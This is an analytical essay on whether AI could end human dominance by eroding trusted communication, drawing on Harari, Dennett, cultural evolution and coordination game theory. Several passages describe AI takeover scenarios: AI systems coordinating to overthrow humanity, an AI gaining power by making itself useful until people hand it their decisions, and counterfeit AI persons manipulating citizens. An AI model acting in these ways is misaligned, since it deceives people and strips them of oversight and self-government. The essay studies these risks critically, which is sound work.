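# Could humans lose their dominance to AI by losing secure coordination with one another?

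## What is the argument, and what does it mean for coordination to be secure?

Humans cooperate with strangers on a far larger scale than any other large animal. States, firms, armies and markets consist mostly of people who have never met and who coordinate largely through words, such as laws, orders, contracts, prices and news. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce words too, along with voices and faces that pass for human. Some also act on their own for long stretches, sending messages and dealing with other AI systems.

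One line of argument about the risks of AI puts these facts together. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Humans have their power over the Earth because they cooperate in very large numbers.
2. Cooperation on that scale depends on communication that people can trust.
3. AI can undermine that communication.
4. People will not repair or replace it in time.
5. So human dominance may end.

Steps 1 to 4 are premises and step 5 is the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Dominance is relative. People who could no longer act together would be poorer and in more danger, yet they would still run the planet if nothing else was able to. So the argument needs the further premise that AI systems will be able to take over decision-making. Premise 3 also leaves open how much communication must be undermined. A fake message that fools one person undermines it a little, but the argument needs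 enough damage to stop large institutions from working.

### Dominance and its loss

Human dominance is the present state in which humans, more than any other agents, decide what happens on Earth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having no central authority and no explicit objectives, and treats its control as a collective ability to set and reset the goals that shape its future. Because this control includes the ability to reset goals, a civilisation that has drifted into a bad state keeps its dominance as long as it can still change course.

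People are disempowered when they lose the ability to influence outcomes or command resources in ways that matter. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power by AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* credits this term to Kulveit and colleagues (2025). In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems rapidly seize control against human wishes.

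Neither has to involve anyone's death. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish permanent disempowerment from both extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and note that people could be permanently disempowered while staying alive and even prosperous. To prove permanent disempowerment, they argue, one must show that meaningful human agency erodes and that every realistic means of restoring it then disappears. Showing that people hand decisions to AI is not enough, because they may keep the right to take those decisions back. The requirement that agency cannot be restored is close to premise 4 and needs its own evidence.

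### What makes coordination secure

Secure coordination means people acting together on messages that meet five conditions: they can identify the sender, nobody has altered the content, opponents cannot secretly read it, each person knows that the others have received it, and those who promise to act mean it. This is a working definition, not a standard term. The first three conditions come from computer security, where engineers call them authentication, integrity and confidentiality. The last two draw on the ideas of common knowledge and credible promises from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices.

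Suppose four hundred warehouse workers get a message on Friday evening, apparently from their union steward, calling on them to walk out at six on Monday morning. If a manager wrote it to find out who would strike, everyone who answers risks punishment. If someone has changed Monday to Tuesday in half the copies, half the workers will walk out a day late. If the company is reading the workers' messages, it has the whole weekend to hire replacements.

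Even if none of that happens, each worker has a reason to hesitate, because a strike of four hundred may win but a strike of nine gets nine people sacked. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Ana has to believe that Ben got the message and that he believes she got it too. Otherwise she should expect him to stay at his post, and she would be foolish to leave hers. In the full version of this, the plan is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A meeting in the canteen produces something close to common knowledge within a minute, because all the workers can see one another listening, which they can't do with four hundred private messages. Even after a meeting, the strike depends on the people who voted for it actually walking out.

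The same holds for facts. *Coordination without truth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the main danger from generative AI is the loss of what it calls shared verifiability. People need to be able to check a claim and to know that others can check it too. A worker who has confirmed that the steward's message is real gains little if the other 399 can't confirm it.

These conditions are in tension. Making the call more public brings it closer to common knowledge but also makes it easier for the company to hear. A union may give up secrecy altogether and announce the date. So "secure" is best read as "secure enough for the task", and a given task may need only three or four of the five conditions. Secure coordination is also not necessarily good, since coup plotters and price-fixing cartels rely on the same conditions.

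### Three routes to the same loss

The warehouse workers can also lose in ways that have nothing to do with bad messages, and here the argument splits into three.

In weakened coordination, AI makes it harder for people to trust one another's messages and act together. For example, half the workers might mistake a real strike call for a fake. This is the route that the numbered steps describe. The AI needs no goals of its own, since a manager, a government or a prankster can use it to make the fakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, warns of this kind of damage: an erosion of "consensus reality" and of people's ability to cooperate and to solve collective action problems, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each person is tempted to hold back. The route depends on all three premises about trust (2, 3 and 4), and on the unlisted premise that AI can take over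 once coordination weakens.

In outmatched coordination, people cooperate as well as they ever did, but AI systems cooperate better. In the strike example, the call gets through and all four hundred workers walk out, but a network of AI agents has already moved every order to other sites. Human communication doesn't have to fail, so the argument no longer needs premises 2 to 4. Instead, it needs the premises that AI systems can work together better than people can and that they do so against human interests. The second is a large addition, because when agents break a strike on the owner's behalf, they change which humans win, but humans still make the decisions. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, openly assumes that AI systems work together and are hostile in *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He asks the reader to suppose AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow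 humanity", and leaves the question of whether they would be motivated to do so for other essays.

In the case of unneeded cooperation, rulers, firms or AI systems no longer need people's cooperation, so withholding it has no force. Warehouse workers could organize a walkout over a secure channel and all take part, and the warehouse would keep running. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) sets out premises for a version of this case. One is that humans end up better off than they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over it or if it is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning roughly that it pursues what they want. Their leverage comes from what the AI depends on them to supply and from the harm they can do to it if bargaining fails. As AI grows more capable, the paper argues, that leverage becomes insufficient and the outcome for humans depends on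 alignment, which lasts only as long as someone reliably penalizes misaligned variants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an economic counterpart, in which people who lose their economic leverage also lose political and social influence.

None of those premises concerns trust in messages. With a perfect system for signing and encrypting messages, workers could trust a call to strike, but the strike would still be useless if AI could do their work. Proof that people can't tell a cloned voice from a real one is also not evidence about whether a warehouse needs workers. The routes are connected, however, because most of the ways people can hurt a stronger party, such as strikes, boycotts and revolts, are collective. If weakened coordination takes those away, people lose some of their leverage before AI has made their labour dispensable.

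### Who has made the argument

No single text seems to state every step of the argument, from human cooperation through trusted communication to the end of human dominance, but several writers have stated large parts of it.

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, published in *The Economist* in April 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari starts from the claim that almost all of human culture is made of language. People created human rights, gods and money by telling stories and writing laws. None of these is a physical fact, and more than 90% of money is now just digital information. He argues that AI has got into the "operating system" of civilisation because it can now generate and manipulate language. Harari used the same metaphor in a text from the month before, which Berkowitz (2023) quotes at length in *AI Devouring Human Culture*.

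Harari then describes how the harm might happen. AI can mass-produce political content, fake news and scriptures for new cults. People will spend hours arguing online with bots whose opinions they cannot change, while the bots refine their messages until they are persuasive. AI can also fake intimacy. Harari gives the example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. If people will risk their jobs for an AI, Harari asks, what else might they do for one? People may also come to consult a single AI adviser about everything and stop looking elsewhere. Finally, and most importantly, AI can produce new ideas, whereas printing and radio spread ideas that humans had come up with. Once AI produces the stories, laws and religions, Harari argues, history's "human-dominated part" is over.

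That is the conclusion of the numbered argument, but Harari reaches it differently. The followers of a cult with AI-written scriptures might cooperate well, but humans would no longer be the authors of the ideas they cooperate around. His remarks on democracy are closer to premises 2 and 3. He says that democracy is a conversation, and that people can no longer take part in one if they can't tell whether the other party is a human or an AI. The first regulation he proposes would therefore require AI to disclose that it is AI, which is in effect a rule about known senders. He also wants safety checks before release, as for new medicines. Both measures are meant to prevent what premise 4 describes, and he thinks there is still time for them.

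The economist Pierre Lemieux replied on Econlib, an economics site, in May 2023. He took the worry seriously but opposed state control of AI as the remedy. He described the problem as a race between discovery, which now includes building something like intelligence, and education, which has to make people streetwise enough that neither robots nor tyrants with robots can swindle them. He thought the future would be bleak if discovery outpaced education. But he expected state control to end with robots unleashed on disobedient individuals, and thought the risk would be lower if many people and institutions shared the technology freely. He also doubted that artificial minds would advance fast, partly because the cost of training them was rising faster than their intelligence. They have since advanced faster than he expected, which gives education less time to keep up but doesn't change the logic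 of his argument.

A reader of the Econlib piece, signing as MarkW, made a more serious objection. People have limited attention, so a flood of bot-written argument need not reach anybody. Most people already ignore calls from unknown numbers, and everyone would if bots started calling in large numbers. Another reader, Dylan, pointed to "wrong number" text scams, in which people chat with a stranger for weeks to build trust before asking for money. A chatbot could run these without the human labour. MarkW seems right that sheer volume persuades no one. But if everybody protects themselves by no longer answering strangers, people lose a way to reach those they don't know, and that may be enough damage to satisfy premise 3.

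The American philosopher Daniel Dennett focused on the identity of the speaker. In an essay published in *The Atlantic* a few weeks after Harari's, he compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money, which societies have punished severely because it undermines the trust they depend on. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people, who can pass for real in many digital settings. Humans are badly equipped to resist them because of what he called the intentional stance, the habit of treating anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and aims. Even experts can hardly switch it off. Counterfeit people can therefore capture attention, play on fears and damage people's ability to reason together, until citizens accept their own subjugation. Daily Nous, in *Dennett on AI* (2023), quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and demanding that the law ban making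 them.

Dennett comes closer than Harari to describing weakened coordination, but he does not argue that humans would lose their dominance. He feared that powerful people, corporations and governments would gain control through these systems. People ruled by other humans would lose their freedom, but humans would still be the dominant species.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, criticized the analogy between fake people and counterfeit money. He argued that counterfeit money mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay salaries. When power passed to parliaments in the nineteenth century, the death penalty for forgery was abolished, and in some periods counterfeit money even helped trade when real coin was short. He added that much of life still happens offline, where politicians vote and people marry in person, and that elaborate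 checks against fraud already surround much of what happens online. He worried more about overreaction, since a society that guards against every fake person may become a surveillance state and destroy trust that way. The point about in-person life is a good one against any claim of total collapse. It is weaker against the argument about dominance, because modern states coordinate millions of people, far more than can meet in person.

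The law professor Joshua Fairfield makes a related argument about law. According to Washington and Lee University's *Josh Fairfield Publishes Articles on AI's Impact on the Law*, *The Last Human Question* (2026) calls the ability to agree on how to live together humanity's "evolutionary superpower". He argues that people reach such agreement through language and shared meaning, and that generative AI "spams the channel" until it drowns out human voices. This covers premises 1 to 3. Fairfield also proposes interventions, so he too treats premise 4 as avoidable.

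The closest thing to a full statement of the argument is Harari's talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Harari said that humans conquered the world with words. Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can carry them, he said, but to build an army somebody has to persuade thousands of strangers to cooperate. He called this humanity's superpower and said that something has now emerged that will take it away. The talk has no step about trust. Harari's claim that AI uses words better than people do, or soon will, is about skill, and humans can lose their lead to a more skilled rival even if every human message stays perfectly secure. On that reading, his argument belongs with outmatched coordination. It also has no premise 4, since he closed by asking the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs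 as legal persons, and told them to decide now because in ten years somebody else would have decided for them.

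## Does human power really come from cooperation through communication?

Premise 1 is that humans have power over the Earth because they cooperate in very large numbers, and Harari adds that they do so with words. The obvious rival explanation is that humans are cleverer than other animals. Anthropologists and psychologists have debated a similar question for decades, although they usually ask why humans could settle almost everywhere rather than why humans rule. By 5,000 years ago, humans lived in nearly every land habitat outside Antarctica, a wider range than any other land vertebrate has reached.

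### Clever individuals or inherited know-how

The psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that almost every food except fruit is part of some other organism's body. Plants defend themselves with poisons and animals with speed, armour or stealth, but these defences improve only over many generations. A person who can reason about cause and effect can build a trap this week and a better one next week, so prey can't evolve defences fast enough to keep up. Pinker adds that prehistoric humans probably killed off many large animals wherever they first arrived, which comes closer to dominance than merely surviving does.

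Pinker thinks that know-how, cooperation between non-relatives and grammatical language evolved together because each makes the other two more valuable. Unlike a fish, know-how can be given away and still kept. This makes it ideal for trading favours, since it is easy to give and valuable to receive, and language makes it even easier to share. Language also depends on cooperation, since nobody gains by sharing information with an enemy. Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked out a burrow, sealed the other exits and dug several holes without success. Then one of them pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig, and they hit the armadillo on the next attempt.

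Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people are probably cleverer than chimpanzees, but that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in the Arctic. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the North West Passage with the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped his two ships at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the local Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

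The comparison is imperfect because lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men. Still, they could reason as well as the Inuit, talk to one another, and work together under naval discipline. They lacked know-how that other people had built up over centuries. The case therefore counts as much against a simple reading of premise 1 as against the theory that brains are enough.

Boyd and colleagues argue that saving people the effort of finding things out for themselves can't fully explain why learning from others helps. While copiers are rare, they do as well as the people they copy and save the effort, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, so their information was first checked longer ago, and conditions may have changed since. Copying spreads until the loss from outdated information cancels the saved effort, and by then the population is no better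 off than if nobody had copied at all.

Culture benefits people only if it also helps them produce good know-how. They can do this by modifying a decent design. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a half-submerged board to the stern of his kayak, hoping to keep it steady while he aimed a gun. The board worked poorly, but younger hunters copied him. They made even cruder versions and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they worked well. People can also copy whoever does best, without needing to know which of that person's habits matter.

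The two accounts disagree about whether people understand why their techniques work. Pinker expects people to use a technique because they, or somebody who taught them, understood why it works, and he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what we call history. Boyd and colleagues think people often don't know why a technique works. Women in Fijian villages avoid certain toxic fish while pregnant or nursing, which protects them from poisoning, but they give quite different reasons for the taboo. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, repeat the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Soaking and toasting make it edible, but cyanide at levels too low to taste still does serious harm over time. A cook who trusted her own judgement and skipped a step would notice nothing wrong for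 a long time.

The two views differ little on most other points. In Pinker's account, hunters learn much of their craft from their elders, and Richerson and Boyd give individual intelligence a key role in improving what people pass on. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and learning bots build virtual artefacts on a computer. Reasoning mattered a good deal for innovation, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Large populations that were only partly connected did best, so more communication is not always better.

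On either account, a human alone is a fairly unimpressive animal, so premise 1 is right to that extent. But the evidence is about pooling knowledge, mostly in small societies, and we can infer little from it about armies or states. Pinker thinks that modern organisations conflict with human social instincts, which is why people left to themselves fill them with relatives and cronies. The evidence is relevant to trust, though, because people who follow practices they can't explain are relying on others to have got them right. Boyd and colleagues note that the same habit spreads harmful practices when the harm isn't obvious.

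### What happens when people lose contact

If know-how is spread across a population, some of it should be lost when the population is split up. Something like this happened to the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but could not make them. They went without for about forty years, until a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how.

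*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models mathematically how a population can lose tools and skills, using Tasmania as its case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. The Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

In the model, *N* people each have some level of skill, *z*, at a task such as making nets. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person, and most of them end up worse. A few do better, through luck or experiment. Henrich assumes that the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average skill then changes in each generation by

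Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- Δz̄ is the change in average skill from one generation to the next.
- α is how far the typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β is how widely the copies vary.
- ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.
- ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, the number of people who learn from one another.

The equation sets two distances against each other. The best of *N* people stands, on average, β ln *N* above the group's mean, and the bigger the group, the better its best member. The copies have a mean that lies α − βε below that best member. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the formula. Setting the result to zero gives the critical population, below which the skill decays:

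N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* simulates the model for a hard skill with α = 9 and an easier one with α = 7, with β = 1 for both. To keep from declining, the hard skill needs a population of about e^8.423, or 4,550 people, and the easier one about 616. If the population falls from 5,000 to 1,000, the easier skill still improves, but by about 0.5 per generation instead of 2.1. The hard skill, which had been improving by 0.1 per generation, declines by 1.5, even though nobody has become less clever.

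The model is relevant to coordination because *N* counts only people in contact with one another. A million people split into bands that never meet would count as many very small populations. The model also assumes that learners can tell who is most skilled. If they judge this poorly, skills decay more easily, so misleading information about who is worth copying could do some of the same damage as isolation.

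### Does the archaeology support the model?

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute the idea that the Tasmanians lost skills because their population shrank. They note that bone points are the only kind of artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. To make one, a person breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. The Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If having fewer teachers causes people to lose the hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

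Henrich's own list of losses is much longer and includes warm clothing, barbed spears and fishing gear, but he wrote that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" these things. Even the evidence that they once fished is disputed, because the old fish bones may have come from seals' stomachs. Henrich replies that never having fished would be just as puzzling. Foragers on Tierra del Fuego, which is further from the equator and has a similar climate, caught fish with lines, nets and barbed spears.

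The critics also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the most skilled person. Henrich had already allowed for this. If people copy the most skilled person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Skills then grow or decay more slowly, but the critical population stays the same unless *p* is zero. That seems a good answer, since young hunters presumably sometimes watch better hunters than their fathers.

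The comparisons between societies are harder to interpret. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and six found no effect of population. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the negative studies used census counts when they should have counted everyone who shares information across group boundaries. They are right about what the theory predicts, but their argument also lets a defender explain away almost any negative result by pointing to unmeasured contact. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had earlier found the predicted effect himself in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, where larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial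 Food-Producing Societies*). Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food running short predicts complex toolkits better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024).

Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that their model depends little on that case, because laboratory experiments also support it. They may be right about the model, but the Polar Inuit are a better historical example of people losing skills along with their contacts, because visitors recorded the loss and the recovery within a lifetime.

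### Plotting against the strong

None of this evidence involves secrecy, which is part of what makes coordination secure. Evidence about secrecy has to come from how people deal with one another. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why nomadic foragers so often live without a boss when chimpanzees and gorillas have domineering males. He concluded that foragers do have a hierarchy, but an upside-down one in which the many keep down anyone who tries to rule. They start by mocking and criticizing him, then shun him, and as a last resort kill him.

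In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham gives language the central role in his account of how humans became a tamer species. Five men who fear a sixth, stronger than any of them, could kill him together at little risk. But a man who attacks alone will probably die, and a man who proposes the killing may be confiding in the bully's friend. Speech lets him start with a mild complaint and go a little further each time the other man complains too. The plot needs every condition of secure coordination. The bully must not overhear, and each plotter has to believe that the others understood the plan and will turn up. Wrangham argues that over thousands of generations such killings weeded out the most violently domineering men.

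There is good evidence that recent foragers acted together against bullies, but little evidence about the distant past. Boehm collected many accounts from foragers. In one of the best known, which the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a community ambushed a man who had killed repeatedly, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body so that they all shared the responsibility. But speech doesn't fossilize, and nobody knows when language became good enough for plotting. Wrangham points to the lighter build of human faces and skulls, which resembles what happens to animals under domestication, but selection against bullies is only one possible cause. He thinks bonobos also became tamer, though they have no language. Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on a leading male and kill him. Language probably made conspiracy safer and more reliable, but conspiracy may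 have been possible without it.

Even if Wrangham is right, his theory explains why some humans get their way over others, not why humans get their way over other species. Humans have never had to work to keep their plans secret from other species, because no animal has ever understood a human plan in any detail or forged a human order. Inuit hunters had to keep a seal from hearing their footsteps, but nothing they said in camp could warn it. Human success against animals therefore doesn't show what would happen against a rival that could both understand human plans and forge human orders.

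### Cooperation without dominance, and intelligence without it

Ants are a difficult case for premise 1. They cooperate in very large numbers but do not dominate the planet, so cooperation on that scale is not enough for dominance. Argentine ants along thousands of kilometres of southern European coast treat one another as nestmates, and other species farm fungus or wage war in huge numbers. Ants do all this with chemical signals that outsiders can forge. Some butterfly caterpillars, for example, smell so much like ant larvae that workers carry them home and feed them.

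Humans can agree to do something new, and ants can't. Ants draw on a small stock of signals, whereas Pinker estimates that a typical English speaker can produce or understand at least 10^20 different sentences. A group that can put a new plan into words can try it soon. But somebody has to think of the plan and the rest have to understand it, so intelligence may be what makes human cooperation so useful.

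Human intelligence may also be a result of cooperation. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose that the mental abilities behind human culture evolved as adaptations to a foraging way of life that already involved shared work among non-relatives and constant movement between camps. In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which each shapes the other, and note that living in groups can also reduce the need for thought. Which came first hardly matters for the argument about AI. If human power needs both intelligence and cooperation, people could lose it by losing their ability to cooperate, even if they stay as clever as they are.

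Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, argued that people have little to fear from AI because intelligence does not by itself bring power. In a 2023 post he wrote that the smartest humans are not the ones who dominate, and that the wish to dominate comes from having evolved in groups with ranks. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have that wish, he said, and orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not. He expected humans to go on setting the agenda, with AI systems resembling a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly do not want the job.

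The writer Karl von Wendt replied that LeCun had assumed AI systems' goals wouldn't conflict with what people want, and that as far as he knew, nobody could build AI that guaranteed this. Where goals do conflict, an AI can get in people's way without wanting status. Von Wendt agreed that winning takes more than intelligence in the usual sense, such as money, connections, a place in an organisation and the trust of others. But he thought AI had advantages of its own, such as speed, memory and the ability to copy itself. He remarked that dictators often start out working for someone else, and thought an AI's easiest course might be to make itself useful until people willingly handed over their decisions.

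Von Wendt's argument is stronger, partly because LeCun uses "dominate" to mean rank within a group. Humans wiped out large animals for food, not for status over them. But LeCun's observation about bosses and staff supports premise 1, since a boss who is less clever than his staff has power only because they cooperate with him. Much of von Wendt's list also consists of other people's cooperation, even though he attributes human dominance to outwitting prey and predators.

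### Are other animals the right comparison?

Contributors to the online forum LessWrong have disputed whether the comparison with animals is relevant to AI. One accepted that coordination through language explains much of human power over other species, but argued that other animals can barely coordinate, while the first AI systems with human-like general abilities will arrive in a culture where people already coordinate and share knowledge. Those systems' advantage over people should therefore be much smaller, at least at first, than people's advantage over animals.

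In a separate discussion there, one commenter called humanity amazing at coordination, citing the dozens of things they use every day but could never make alone. Another answered that doing better than mice may be the wrong test, and suggested fixed standards, such as whether people wear masks in a pandemic or refrain from faking data about medicines. Fixed standards are more useful because humans could coordinate far better than animals and still not well enough to manage a new and capable rival.

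Someone replied to the first contributor that the same reasoning favors AI. If humanity's strength lies in the whole, and each person's intelligence is only a component, then a society of AI systems that can copy themselves and learn directly from one another's experience should beat human society for the same reason that humans beat chimpanzees. Others on the forum were less sure. Early systems may not be able to share what they have learned unless their makers train them to, and a system that reads another's source code still has to verify that the other is actually running that code.

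## Why does power depend on trusted messages, and how little interference does it take to stop people acting together?

Rulers rely on other people to carry out their orders. If a president orders an arrest, a police officer who doubts the order will look at what the other officers are doing. People who want to remove the president have the same problem, since none of them wants to protest alone. Premise 2 is that large-scale cooperation depends on communication that people can trust. The best case for it comes from game theory, which treats both obeying a ruler and rebelling against one as coordination games.

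If Ana and Ben were the only two workers in the warehouse, their strike would have two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither worker can do better by changing only their own choice. Either both walk out or both stay. Walking out together is better for both, but staying is safer. Ana can't work out from the payoffs alone which outcome to expect, so she has to rely largely on messages.

### Two generals and a lost message

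Computer scientists call an extreme version of this the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions win if they attack together, but either one loses if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

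The first general sends a message to attack at dawn. He won't attack until he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. Now the second general is in doubt, because the first will stay in camp if the enemy caught that messenger. If the first general replies to the confirmation, he is in doubt again, because he doesn't know whether his reply arrived.

No number of messengers solves this. Suppose some plan worked, and take the shortest exchange of messages after which both generals attack. The enemy might catch the last messenger. The general who sent him can't tell, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack too, even without that message, or the plan would leave one division fighting alone. So the last message was unnecessary, and the exchange wasn't the shortest. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the result that under any correct plan,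 neither general ever attacks.

"Correct" here rules out even a tiny chance that one division attacks alone. Real generals would send twenty messengers and accept the remaining risk. But Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that players who are willing to take risks can still fail to coordinate.

In a version with Ana and Ben, a good opportunity to act together occasionally arises, and only Ana can see it. When one does, her computer automatically emails Ben's, and the two computers keep replying to each other until an email gets lost. Suppose that one email in a hundred gets lost, that acting together gains each of them 10, and that whoever acts alone loses 40. A typical exchange runs to dozens of emails, so Ana knows that Ben knows about the opportunity, Ben knows that she knows this, and so on for dozens of levels.

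If Ben receives nothing, there is probably no opportunity, so he stays put. If Ana has sent one email and had no reply, either her email got lost or his reply did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because a reply can only get lost if the email arrived. If her email got lost, Ben knows nothing and she would act alone. Her expected payoff from acting is therefore 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 40, or about −15, so she stays put as well. Next, suppose Ben received one email, replied and heard no more. Most likely his reply got lost, which puts Ana in the position just described, so he should stay put. The same reasoning applies however many emails they exchange, so they never act.

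*Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and for larger groups who meet in public but never all at once. But few real people would follow the reasoning through ninety steps. If Ana expects Ben to stop reasoning after three steps and act, she should act too.

The result also depends heavily on who tells whom. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players directly, and they can coordinate as long as messages seldom fail. With the payoffs above, Ana should act on the mediator's message if she thinks it at least 80% likely that Ben got his, so the two can coordinate even if the mediator loses up to one message in five. When the same players email each other instead, they can fail even if only one email in a hundred is lost.

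### What a public announcement adds

Public announcements can be useful even when they contain no news. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. He asks again, and both say yes.

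Alice reasoned that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have known from the announcement that he was the muddy one. But he said he didn't know, so she must be muddy too. She could work this out only because she learned from the announcement that Bob knew there was mud. If the father had told each child privately, neither would have learned anything useful.

A government can therefore have good reason to suppress a speech about something everybody already knows. If every resident of a town privately knows that the mayor steals, they learn from a public accusation only that the others know it too, but they may have been waiting to learn that before acting together.

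Strict common knowledge is unattainable wherever messages may fail, but Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms that people and computers can reach. It may be enough for everybody to learn of the plan eventually, or within an hour. These weaker forms help more with tasks like a rent strike, which can gather support over a month, than with an ambush, which needs everybody to act at the same moment.

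### One person missing from a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others in a crowd they must see join before they join too. He imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. The person with threshold 2 then sees two people rioting and joins them, and this continues until all 100 riot.

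Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would blame a mob of radicals for the first event and a lone troublemaker for the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The absence of protest is therefore poor evidence that people are content.

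Granovetter puts this in an equation. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share with a threshold of *x* or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The gap at 1 is an artificial case, but crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve can be just as sensitive. If the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, the equation gives about four rioters. If the standard deviation is 13, nearly everybody riots.

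Some of this sensitivity comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each person's chance of joining rise smoothly as the crowd approaches and passes their threshold. In one of their settings, people act against their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average, mostly when the crowd is close to the threshold size. When one person is rioting, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining. The riot therefore usually gets past the gap in thresholds, and most of the unpredictability disappears. The effect is stronger in larger groups.

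Removing one random person seems unlikely to stop a large crowd. An opponent who makes everybody more cautious, for example by making them doubt the call to act, is a bigger problem. If all 100 thresholds rise by 20, then by Macy and Evtushenko's formula hardly anybody joins by chance and the riot doesn't start.

### How many forgeries does it take?

Here is an invented example, with invented numbers. People receive a call to gather tonight. Somebody who joins gains 10 if the call is genuine and loses 40 if the police sent it as a trap. Staying at home gains and loses nothing. Nobody can tell the two kinds of call apart, so all anyone has to go on is *q*, the share of such calls that are genuine. Joining is then worth

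10q − 40(1 − q) = 50q − 40

on average, so people should join only if at least 80% of calls are genuine.

- If 90% are genuine, joining is worth 9 − 4 = +5, and people join.
- If 75% are genuine, joining is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, and people stay at home.

The police need only three convincing fakes for every ten genuine calls, since only 77% of calls would then be genuine. The genuine calls then fail too, although nobody has blocked or altered them. The police don't need people to believe the fakes, and might not need to send any. A rumour that a quarter of all calls were traps would have the same effect if people believed it.

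The 80% depends on the stakes, because people join only if the share of calls that are genuine is at least the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the penalty were a fine that cost people 10 instead of 40, they would join as long as half the calls were genuine. Forgery is therefore most effective at stopping people from joining where the punishment is harsh.

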